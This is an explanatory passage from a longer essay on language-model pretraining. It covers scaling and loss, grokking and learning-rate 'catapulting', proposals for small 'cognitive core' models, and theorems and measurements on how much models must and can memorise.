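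Running time is a bigger problem. If $\tau$ is the limit on the distinguisher's running time, the bound for the model is

$$\tau \cdot (k\,2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)}$$

For passages of only ten tokens and a tolerance of 0.1, the quantity in brackets is 10,240 and the exponent is a constant times 1,000. No computer could run for that long. Cao and Vempala think exponential time is unavoidable for some texts, such as those that require factoring to predict, though they expect better bounds for texts with a more convenient structure.

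The theorem also allows rare failures, because the advantage is an average. Suppose one passage in 1,000 requires a certain logical step and the model always gets it wrong. A perfect test for that step has an advantage of at most 0.001, so the model still satisfies the theorem with a tolerance of 0.01. Lowering the tolerance to 0.001 would rule out larger failures, but it multiplies the bound on model size by 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the rare, important tokens that worry critics. The theorem also compares the model with its training text, so a model that reproduces human errors at the human rate satisfies it.

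### The training task and the thinking

Some people reject all these arguments because they see a language model as "just" a next-token predictor. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that this confuses the task that shaped a system with the thinking it does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about either.

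Alexander also draws a closer comparison, with the human brain. According to a theory in neuroscience called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself. In an example Alexander admits is oversimplified, a child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still ends up doing arithmetic.

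His example from a language model is Anthropic's study of how Claude predicts line breaks. To do this, Claude has to track how many characters are already on the line. It represents the count as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions. A separate dimension for every possible count would take about 100 dimensions, while a single dimension wouldn't allow precise enough comparisons. Claude compares the count with the expected line length by an operation similar to rotating one curve against another. Nobody designed this method, and it's very different from looking up which token usually follows the last one.

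The distinction answers the objection that models "just" predict the next token, but it doesn't show how much thinking a particular model does. Evolution produced humans, but it also produced jellyfish, which have no brain. The line-break example also gives critics of the objective some support, since it shows a model using capacity on a formatting habit that few users care about.

### How soon ability arrives

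Even if perfect prediction requires understanding, real models may never get close enough to perfect for it to matter. nost made this objection by dividing the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

1. More computing power and data will keep lowering the loss, without new ideas.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the irreducible entropy.
3. A model that reached that point would have a large share of all human abilities.
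4. As the loss falls, models become more intelligent fast enough to matter.

nost accepted the first three. On the third, the post gives the example of a model that can't write a textbook on étale cohomology, a difficult area of mathematics, and so must be losing some bits on such textbooks. Others have questioned the first step. AI Snake Oil, a newsletter, argued in 2024 that developers were already close to running out of high-quality text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) defends scaling but points out that it works only with very careful engineering.

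nost's main objection was to the fourth step. The first three describe where the process ends and give no information about how quickly ability grows along the way. If ten times as much computing power makes a model noticeably smarter, the argument matters now. If it takes 100 further factors of ten, it never will. In the worst case, most of the important abilities might require removing a final sliver of loss too small to measure.

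A formula that Branwen took from the GPT-3 paper shows how slowly the loss falls:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

Here $L$ is the loss in nats per token and $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day). GPT-3 used 3,640, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much would give 1.24, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much. The formula doesn't show which abilities appear at which loss, and it can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually predict a loss below the entropy of text.

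Cao and Vempala also give a simpler bound that suggests how close to the entropy a model's loss might have to be. If the loss exceeds the entropy by $\delta$ nats per token, no test on passages of *k* tokens can have an advantage above $\sqrt{k\delta/2}$. To guarantee an advantage of at most 0.1 on passages of 100 tokens, $\delta$ has to be 0.0002 nats, or about 0.0003 bits. Kimi-K2-Base's estimated excess of 0.04 bits per byte is about 0.16 bits per token if tokens average four bytes, which is hundreds of times too high. At the losses models have reached, the bound therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage that low even on 100-token passages. A model can still write well at these losses, because the bound covers every possible test.

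Branwen had raised the same doubt in 2020. The argument felt "too much like a magic trick", because other methods can also solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Branwen worried that training might require more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, but was persuaded by GPT-3.

### The gains from scale

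GPT-3 used much the same method as GPT-2 but had 117 times as many parameters. It could do some arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen, in a comparison that nost quotes, had to read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find a good one, but only about five of GPT-3's. Branwen argued that if one increase in scale did so much, further increases should do more.

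Branwen wrote that loss fell by about half between the two models, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was closer to a quarter, though the two losses were measured on different text. The correction helps Branwen's case, because the same improvement in ability came with a smaller fall in loss.

nost thought people were misreading the improvement. A test that uses prompts measures both whether a model can do a task and whether it can tell which task the prompt is asking for, and larger models get better at both. GPT-3 translated French better after seeing examples, but nobody learns French from 100 sentences, so the examples must mainly have shown it that a translation was wanted. On most tasks in its own paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further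 on each task, usually with more examples. To nost, this suggested that scale mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

In the comments on nost's post, a researcher who writes as janus replied that reliability can determine whether a model succeeds at a task. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one serious mistake ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time succeeds in about 0.003% of attempts. At 99% per token it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in about 90%. Going from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by only about 0.14 bits per token, if the probability the model gives to the right token rises by the same amount. A small fall in loss can therefore produce a large gain in ability, as long as it affects the tokens the task depends on.

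nost hadn't considered this argument before, but replied that it applies only while a model's accuracy is passing through the critical range. Writing ordinary prose also takes many steps, and its quality had improved smoothly, partly because an odd word rarely ruins a paragraph.

They also disagreed about what GPT-3 had learned. janus asked it to sort lists of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time with a plain description of the task, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like Python documentation. janus took this as evidence that GPT-3 had learned to sort but couldn't always use the ability. nost suspected GPT-3 was averaging over compressed memories of programming tutorials, which would explain why the result depended so much on the wording. Both explanations fit these figures. Much longer lists would be a better test, because a general method should still work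 on them and memories of short examples shouldn't.

nost agreed that memorisation would eventually stop being enough, but expected it to keep lowering the loss for a long time first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen accepted much of this, writing that a GPT model memorises an enormous number of facts before reasoning is worth learning. The remaining disagreement was about how long that stage lasts.

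nost also predicted that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. Later models have done far more than that, but lower prediction loss doesn't deserve all the credit, because developers also made much heavier use of reinforcement learning. Nor did the models simply keep getting bigger. As Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, reported, the leading models at the end of 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

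## The case that memorising gets in the way of general reasoning

The arguments so far are about stored facts taking up capacity that a model could use for something else. A third position is that memorising does harm even when there is capacity to spare. A network that can easily store its training examples soon predicts them almost perfectly, and finding the rule behind them would then barely improve its training score. A bigger model wouldn't fix this by itself, since it would store the examples even more easily.

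Branwen developed this position in the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, begun in April 2024 and revised in 2025. Branwen rated the essay's claims "unlikely".

### Forgetful people and models that remember

Branwen suggests that people generalise better than language models partly because they remember less. People forget nearly all of their early childhood, and many can't say which way Lincoln faces on an American penny. GPT-3 could memorise whole pages after training on them once. Yet the models of 2024 made baffling mistakes on simple problems, even when their training text contained plenty of examples.

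Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, made the same comparison in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that poor memory helps people because it forces them to look for general patterns. A language model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice, and Karpathy thinks that everything it remembers probably distracts it.

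Branwen also looks at people with extraordinary memories. Before he was two, Kim Peek, the inspiration for the film *Rain Man*, memorised the books his parents read to him, but as an adult he couldn't explain many common proverbs. Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied, remembered exactly how a face had looked but had trouble recognising it when it changed.

These cases are weak evidence because many people with such memories also have brain injuries or other neurological conditions, which could account for the difficulties. Branwen also cites research on spaced repetition (memorising material by reviewing it at intervals) in which better memory improved understanding.

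### How grokking works

The best evidence that memorising can come before understanding, and can hide a lack of it, comes from very small networks. In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a network that had memorised its training examples could begin to generalise much later in training, an effect they called grokking.

A typical task is division modulo a prime number, where only remainders count. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. Researchers train the network on half of all the possible problems and test it on the other half. Grokking then happens in four steps:

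1. The network memorises the training problems. It gets all of them right, but does little better than guessing on the others.
2. Training continues. The loss on the training problems is already close to zero, so much of the remaining pressure comes from weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Storing many separate answers takes large parameters, and weight decay keeps wearing them down.
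3. A general method of division slowly develops alongside the stored answers. It gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters, so weight decay favours it.
4. The general method takes over, and accuracy on the test problems climbs, sometimes to 100%.

Accuracy on the training problems is perfect both before and after the change, so anyone who watched only that figure would miss it.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the third step by comparing the efficiency of the two solutions. A network computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, and a more efficient solution produces larger logits from parameters of the same overall size. Varma and colleagues propose that memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the general method doesn't, so the two are equally efficient at some critical number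 of examples.

Suppose that the general method incurs a weight-decay penalty of 40 units however many examples there are, and that memorising incurs a penalty of 0.02 units per example. The penalties are equal at 2,000 examples. With 5,000 examples, the penalty for memorising is 100 units, so training eventually favours the general method. With 1,000 examples, it is only 20 units, so weight decay does not push the network to stop memorising.

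According to the theory, a network that has learned the general method from 5,000 examples should go back to memorising if training continues on only 1,000 of them, because memorising that few is more efficient than using the general method. Varma and colleagues did observe networks falling from perfect to low test accuracy, which they call "ungrokking". They also found "semi-grokking", a late improvement that stops at partial accuracy, which makes sense if the two methods are about equally efficient.

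Grokking only partly supports the third position. It shows that a network can score perfectly on its training data without having learned the rule. But the memorised solution doesn't permanently block the general one, and on this theory the remedy is more data.

### Whether larger models memorise first

If a good memory leads training to the wrong solution, larger models should be more likely to memorise before they generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this by training small transformers on modular division. They varied the models' width and the size of the prime, and ran each combination ten times from different random starting points.

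They measured two times for each combination. The generalising time was the number of passes through the training problems before the model got 99% of the test problems right. The memorising time was the number of passes the same model needed to get 99% right on an equal amount of data with random answers, which it could only memorise.

The smallest models learned neither the answers nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalised with no delay, and even larger ones memorised first and generalised later. A lack of capacity can't explain why the middle group skipped memorising, because models with more than enough capacity to memorise the answers also generalised at once. For the prime 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, which a model of about 55,000 parameters could store by Song and Ye's estimate of capacity.

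Speed explains the result better. The memorising time depended on the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill, which Song and Ye call *f*:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\, e^{11.1 f}$$

Data that would fill half of a model's capacity took about 3,100 passes to memorise. In a model five times larger, the same data would fill a tenth of the capacity and take about 37 passes. A small model with spare capacity therefore learns the rule before it has finished memorising, whereas a large one memorises everything almost immediately.

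Song and Ye compared the model size at which the two times were equal with the size at which grokking began in all ten runs. Across ten primes, the rank correlation was 0.988, although the predicted size was typically about 48% too high. A larger prime means more training problems, which take longer to memorise, so Song and Ye also predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They still found a few cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

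These results fit the claim that a good memory makes training reach the memorised solution first, but they don't show that it delays the general one. In these experiments, larger models, which had more memory, also generalised in fewer passes through the data, though each pass took more computation. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, doubling the number of parameters cut the generalising time by slightly more than half. The delay between memorising and generalising appeared because memorising had sped up even more.

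The experiments cover only modular arithmetic, and the formulas need new measurements for each task or training method. The generalising time may also include some memorising, because a model can do both at once.

### A huge model and very little text

Branwen thinks language models are stuck in something like the first step of grokking. Training moves the parameters downhill to a nearby point where the loss is low, and there the model tends to rely on a mixture of memorised text and statistical shortcuts. The shortcuts work on ordinary new text but fail on unusual cases, so standard tests don't reveal the problem. Branwen writes that "too-extensive memorization is the enemy of abstraction". The true general method may need very different parameters, which small downhill steps from the memorised solution are unlikely to reach.

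Branwen's proposed remedy is to alternate between high and low learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. At a high rate, much larger steps throw the network out of its current solution, which is the "catapulting" of the title, and the loss jumps. A low rate then lets the network settle into a new solution. Simple, general solutions work with many different parameter settings, so the network is less likely to be thrown out of them.

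The full recipe is close to the opposite of current practice:

- The model would have more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, arranged in many narrow layers.
- It would train on only about 100 million words, which developers would select for quality and variety and strip of repetition.
- It would go through this text several times if necessary, with the learning rate rising and falling.

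That is at least 100,000 parameters for every word. By contrast, Patel's figures for Meta's Llama 3 work out at more than 200 tokens for every parameter. Branwen's recipe seems likely to make the model memorise everything, and Branwen does expect it to memorise at first. The high learning rates would then keep disrupting the stored details, which depend on precise parameter values, until general skills replaced them. Developers could afterwards shrink the model and train it on as many facts as they liked.

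Branwen suggests trying the idea on arithmetic first. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, such as those with more digits than the model has practised, and compare training methods on these alone. A catapulted model might do worse than an ordinary one at the start, so what matters is how quickly its errors fall as training grows. Suppose an ordinary model gets 40% of the hard problems wrong and a catapulted one 80%, and their error rates fall with the amount of training $C$ as

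$$0.4\,C^{-0.1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8\,C^{-0.2}$$

With 1,024 times as much training, both models have an error rate of 20%, and beyond that the catapulted model does better. Researchers could then examine its internal workings to see whether it had learned a real method of arithmetic.

Branwen knew of almost no research on language models this large, or on cycling the learning rate in large ones. The blogger Sean Goedecke reviews the nearest evidence in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, and it isn't encouraging. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train good models on very little text, has run for four years without producing a leap in generalisation. Another group trained a model with 9 billion parameters on limited data and saw no big jump either. Goedecke expects Branwen to reply that these models were far too small and perhaps needed longer training. That may be right,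 but Branwen could say the same of almost any failed run that cost less than billions of dollars, which makes the cheap arithmetic test more important.

It's also unclear whether language has an underlying structure that a model could grok. Modular division follows one short rule, and a network that finds it can answer every problem. Goedecke thinks language may have comparably deep structure, because it reflects how the world and human minds work, but calls this an open question. Even if language has such structure, a model would have to memorise arbitrary facts such as Marian Pryce's birthplace.

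Language models may also have grokked already. Goedecke describes a paper in which test performance rose slightly early in training, fell, and then jumped, while the amount of memorised text grew smoothly throughout. He points out that this pattern is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning, because a model may need to store some examples before it can generalise from them. Developers have also greatly improved their models since 2024 without catapulting. Goedecke attributes the largest advances to training in step-by-step reasoning and better reinforcement learning.

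### A small model with few facts

Karpathy also wants models to remember less, but he would make them much smaller. He told Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills a model with knowledge, and it builds the internal procedures that let it solve problems and pick up patterns from its prompt. He thinks the knowledge is probably holding models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet.

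He proposes a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the procedures for thinking and loses most of the facts. He guesses that about a billion parameters would be enough. He said that in 20 years people could have a productive conversation with a model of that size, which would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

Karpathy blames the size of today's models on their training data. A random document from a pretraining corpus is more likely to be a list of stock tickers than a newspaper article, and a model needs many parameters to compress so much rubbish. He calls most of this compression "memory work instead of cognitive work". Developers could use existing models to select better text, then train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation).

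Karpathy combines two complaints. His complaint that rubbish takes up parameters repeats the argument about capacity, and better data would help with it whether or not memory is distracting. Only his claim that models rely too much on what they know belongs to the third position, and he offered no experiment to support it.

He also accepted that a core would need some knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't reason internally. A doctor who has never heard that a certain blood-pressure drug can cause a cough has no reason to check the drug's side effects when a patient coughs. Branwen similarly accepts some memorising, and compares the memorising stage of grokking to a student learning the facts before understanding them. He objects mainly to large amounts of redundant trivia. Neither says how a developer would tell in advance which facts a model needs in order to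 reason.

### Deleting memorised text from a trained model

A cognitive core is possible only if memory and reasoning use different parts of a network. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for this division in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model whose training text is public.

The method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values in a particular direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to many parameters. A memorised passage depends on precise parameter values, so some directions have high curvature for that passage, but these directions differ from one passage to the next. If a direction has a curvature of 500 for one passage in 100,000 and zero for the rest, its average is 0.005. A direction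 that half of all passages use, with a curvature of only 2, has an average of 1. Averaging over a lot of text therefore gives low curvature for the directions used for memorised passages and higher curvature for those used for general skills.

Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens. Let $W$ be a weight matrix, the grid of parameters by which part of a layer multiplies its inputs. They found the main patterns $v_j$ in its inputs, with strengths $\mu_j$, and the main patterns $u_i$ in the gradients at its output, with strengths $\lambda_i$. (A gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change.) Each pair of patterns gives one direction in $W$, with an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i \mu_j$. They kept the pairs with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest:

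$$W_{\text{edited}} = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} \left(u_i^{\top} W v_j\right) u_i v_j^{\top}$$

Here $S$ is the set of pairs they kept, and the expression in brackets is the amount of each pair that $W$ contains. They edited two matrices in each of three late layers. The calculation needed no list of memorised passages, though they used one to choose which layers to edit. They then compared the edited model with the original.

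| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit removed most of the recitation and left logical reasoning almost intact, so the two must rely on partly different directions. But it raised perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, from 19.0 to 22.8 on held-out text. That is about 0.26 extra bits per token, so the deleted directions had also helped the model predict text it hadn't memorised.

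These figures give little support to Karpathy's claim that memory distracts a model. If he were right, deleting so much memorised text should have clearly improved reasoning, but most of the logic scores changed little. Merullo and colleagues do show one true-or-false puzzle that the model got right only after the edit. Branwen's claim is harder to test this way because it concerns how the model develops during training. If memorising led the model to a poor way of reasoning early on, deleting the memories afterwards would leave it in place.

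Memorising did more obvious harm in an image classifier. The researchers had given random labels to 10% of its training pictures, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. Before a similar edit, the classifier gave the random label for 82% of these pictures. After the edit, it did so for only 3.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. But the classifier had memorised wrong answers, which are more likely to mislead a model than correct but useless facts.

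Accuracy on questions answered from memory fell mostly for rare facts. It barely changed for the largest city of a country but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. This would suit a cognitive core, which could keep common knowledge and look up the rest.

Arithmetic is a harder case for the proposal. In one problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original had and wrote out the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. The original model may have stored many sums as separate facts, or it may have a precise method of calculation that it rarely uses for other text. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which, because both would appear as flat directions. If the model does have a real method, deleting whatever it doesn't use for most text would remove some of its reasoning along with the trivia.

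## Whether low loss requires memorising, and how much a model stores

On some kinds of data, a model can't memorise less and still predict well, although Branwen and Karpathy's aim of reducing memorisation assumes that it can. Two theorems describe cases in which the most accurate learner (a training method that takes in data and produces a model) has to store individual training examples, including details that don't help prediction. Researchers have separately measured how much real language models store, using several methods.

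### Cases that appear only once

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that accuracy can depend on memorising training labels, which theorists had usually treated as a fault. Feldman wanted to explain why image classifiers often label 95–100% of their training pictures correctly but only 50–80% of new ones. Classifiers with such a gap must have learned many training labels one by one, and the same methods can even learn labels that researchers assigned at random.

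Feldman measures how far a model gets a label right because that very example was in the training data:

$$\text{mem} = \Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{trained with the example}] - \Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

If 95% of training runs that include a certain photograph of a bird produce a model that labels it correctly, and only 20% of runs without it do, the photograph's score is 0.75.

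Pictures of birds differ in species, angle and lighting. A few kinds of picture are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail, so many kinds appear exactly once in a training set of *n* pictures. Some of these kinds make up roughly one in *n* of all pictures and have a fair chance of appearing again, while others are so rare that they almost certainly won't. Memorising a picture is useful only if its kind is likely to appear again, but a model that has seen one picture of each kind can't tell the two sorts apart. It therefore has to memorise the useless examples as well to benefit from the useful ones.

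Feldman's theorem puts a price on forgetting them:

$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of singletons the model gets wrong})$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the chance that a new picture belongs to the same kind as a given singleton. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training pictures, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training pictures, or 8,500, are singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/50,000. If a model only guesses among ten possible labels for the singletons, it gets about 7,650 of them wrong, which adds 7 percentage points to its error. This is a large increase, since the lowest possible error in this example is about 15%.

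The argument applies even to some wrong labels. If the only photograph of a rare bird is mislabelled, the learner has no evidence against the label and should usually fit it. If the bird is common, the other photographs provide evidence that the label is wrong.

As evidence, Feldman cites experiments with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Private training reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on a set of house-number photographs, but only from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits. This fits the theory, although private training also adds random noise, which may explain part of the drop.

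*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory directly on language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites experiments on images and language as support for the theory, but notes that it's unclear how far proofs of this kind apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorising rare cases can help a model handle new combinations of them. If that's right, a model that remembers one rare surname and one rare occupation would handle a sentence containing both better than a model that remembers neither.

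Marian Pryce's birthplace could easily be a singleton in a language model's corpus. If later pages mention her, a model that forgot the town incurs about 10 extra bits of loss each time, but she may never come up again. Feldman's theorem covers only accuracy and ignores storage limits, so it describes what the most accurate learner would do with ample capacity. The small models that Gu and colleagues trained had limited capacity and skipped rare biographies altogether.

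### A next-symbol task

Feldman's theorem is about labels, which contain very little information. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to whole examples, using a simplified form of next-token prediction.

In their task, the data comes from *N* sources, which they call subpopulations. Each source has its own reference string of *d* bits, generated by coin tosses. A training example gives the source's number and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, and the learner has to predict the next bit. Noise flips each bit of the example, including the answer, with a fixed probability. The learner knows these rules but not the reference strings.

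Here is a small instance with eight-bit strings. Suppose the learner receives only one example from this source.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference string | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Training example | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The training example consists of five bits and the answer, which is the sixth. Noise flipped the third bit from 1 to 0. Now the model has to complete new examples from the same source:

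- After three bits, it needs the fourth. The stored example has a 1 there, which is right.
- After two bits, it needs the third. The stored example has a 0, so the model repeats the error.
- After six bits, it needs the seventh. It has never seen that bit, so it can only guess.

Because the reference string came from coin tosses, no bit helps predict another. A new example could stop at any point, so the model needs all six bits it received. If it discards one, it has to guess whenever that bit is the answer.

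Some of what the model stores is useless, though. Someone who already knew the reference string could work out from the model that noise had flipped the third bit of the training example. That fact doesn't help predict any other example. The model stores it because the learner couldn't distinguish the flipped bit from the correct ones.

Brown and colleagues prove a lower bound on this irrelevant information for any learner whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest possible:

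$$I(X; M \mid P) \;\ge\; s\,\frac{d+1}{2}\left[\,h(f) - h\!\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{t\,(1-2f)^2}\right)\right] - n\log_2 N$$

The left side is the information that the model $M$ contains about its training data $X$, beyond what one could learn from the true sources $P$. Morris and colleagues later adapted this idea to define memorisation. On the right, $n$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the expected number of singletons, $t$ is the chance that a new example comes from the same source as a singleton, and $f$ is the chance that noise flips a bit. The function $h$ gives the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with a given probability.

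Suppose there are 1,000 equally common sources, 1,000 training examples, reference strings of 999 bits and a flip probability of 10%. About 368 of the examples are singletons. They contain 500 bits each on average, or 184,000 in total. Since $h(0.1)$ is 0.469, about 86,000 of these bits describe which positions the noise flipped. Subtracting $n \log_2 N$, about 10,000, gives a bound of 76,000 bits of irrelevant information for a learner with the lowest possible error.

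In this instance, a little under half of what the model stores about its singletons is irrelevant. With a flip probability of 25%, the share rises to 81%. It's higher still in a second task, where the model has to identify which of many clusters a long string of bits belongs to. With 1,000 clusters and strings of 10,000 bits, each cluster may fix only about 3% of the positions, and the rest are random. A learner with one example of a cluster can't tell which positions matter, so it has to store a large part of the string to predict well. When Brown and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on such data, they could recover over 97% of the singletons' bits just by querying the models.

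The theorem applies only to learners that are very close to optimal. In the example with 1,000 sources, a learner whose error is 0.1 percentage points above the lowest possible must still store about 63,000 irrelevant bits. At 1 percentage point above, the bound is negative, so it no longer implies that the learner must store any. Nobody knows how close language models are to optimal on real text, so it is unclear whether a bound of this kind would apply to them.

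The need to memorise also depends on the amount of data, because it generally comes from having too few examples of each source. With 10,000 examples from the same 1,000 sources, there would be fewer than one singleton on average, and the learner could work out most of each reference string by majority vote and ignore the noise. A learner that already knew the reference strings could make the best possible predictions without using its training data, so a low loss doesn't in itself require memorising.

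The theorem's setting differs from language-model pretraining in two more ways. The theorem measures error by the number of wrong answers, whereas pretraining uses log loss. It also assumes that the sources are independent, whereas real documents share grammar, facts and ways of reasoning. Brown and colleagues expect a weaker result to hold for related sources, provided each example mixes useful and useless details that the learner can't tell apart.

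### How many bits a model can store

The theorems describe what a learner would have to store, but not how much a model can store. Morris and colleagues estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits and a full sequence contained 704.

A model with 6.86 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 sequences. Training it on more sequences didn't raise the total. In models of different sizes, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, with individual models storing between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits of memory for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra memory didn't store any data. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not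 find the most efficient way to store the data. Earlier researchers had used a different method and estimated about 2 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text with duplicates removed. When there was little text, the models memorised most of it. With more text, the total amount they memorised rose until it reached their capacity. Their loss on new text got worse as the amount of training text approached that point and improved quickly beyond it, a pattern called double descent. One explanation is that a model that can't store every passage separately has to rely on what the passages have in common, so it begins to generalise. Morris and colleagues describe this shift to generalising as the start of grokking, although in the modular-division experiments it came from training longer on the same data, and here it came from adding data.

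This matters for the claim that memorising gets in the way of reasoning. The grokking experiments used models that could store their whole training set, and large language models are nowhere near able to do that. Take an invented model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 28.8 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ GB}$$

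Spread over all 15 trillion tokens, the model's storage capacity is about 0.002 bits per token. At the estimated floor of 0.59 bits per byte, and with four bytes to a token, each token contains about 2.4 bits that no model could predict. The random part of the corpus is therefore about 1,200 times larger than what the model can store.

The calculation extrapolates to an invented model 400 times larger than any used to measure capacity. The study covered models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the random-sequence experiments that measured capacity used models with only 100,000 to 20 million. The invented model would also have to fit grammar, arithmetic and everything else it learned into the same 3.6 GB.

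Even so, 3.6 GB can hold a lot of trivia. If a fact like "Ludlow" takes 10 bits, the model could store 2.9 billion of them if it stored nothing else. The arithmetic shows that a model can't memorise most of the documents it trains on, but not how much of its capacity goes to facts that nobody wants.

Morris and colleagues used the larger models to test a formula for how well someone could tell, from a model's loss on a passage, whether the passage was in its training data. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They chose amounts of training data for which the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The scores for models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters were within about 0.03 of the lowest and highest predictions, but were only 0.66 and 0.71 where the formula predicted 0.75. For models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as most now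 are, the formula predicts 0.5, which would mean that the loss on an average passage doesn't indicate whether the model was trained on it.

### Memorising at the point of best learning

Averages over a whole corpus can hide what happens to individual passages. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can reach its best performance on new text without memorising any of its training strings. They trained 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on artificial languages generated by known grammars, repeating the same strings many times. They defined the point of best learning as the pass through the training strings at which average loss on new strings from the same language was lowest.

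Their answer depends on what counts as memorising, and they compared three definitions:

- Recollection: the loss on the string is below a fixed threshold, such as 0.2.
- Counterfactual memorisation: the loss is lower than that of a model trained for the same time without the string.
- Contextual memorisation: the loss is lower than the best that a model trained without the string ever reaches.

Ghosh and colleagues explain the third definition, contextual memorisation, by imagining a German speaker and an English speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words, so they need to memorise less to recite it. Contextual memorisation counts only recall that goes beyond the best guess someone could make from knowing the language.

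An invented string shows how far the definitions can disagree.

| Pass through the data | Loss without the string in training | Loss with it in training | What begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Counterfactual memorisation |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.65 | |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Contextual memorisation |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | Recollection |

If the model has learned the language as a whole best at the fourth pass, it has already memorised this string by then under two definitions but not under the third.

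The definitions disagreed in the same way in the experiments. In a language whose strings were hard to predict, nearly all the training strings counted as memorised under the contextual and counterfactual definitions at the point of best learning, but none did under recollection. In a more predictable language, a sizeable share counted as memorised under the first two definitions, and almost all did under recollection. Ghosh and colleagues prefer the contextual definition and conclude that some memorising is unavoidable.

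The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a string counts as memorised if training on it lowers its loss even slightly below the lowest that a model could reach without training on it. Most training on a small set of strings will have that effect on some of them. A weighted measure that accounts for how far the loss falls was also above zero at the point of best learning, but this doesn't mean that a model could recite the strings either.

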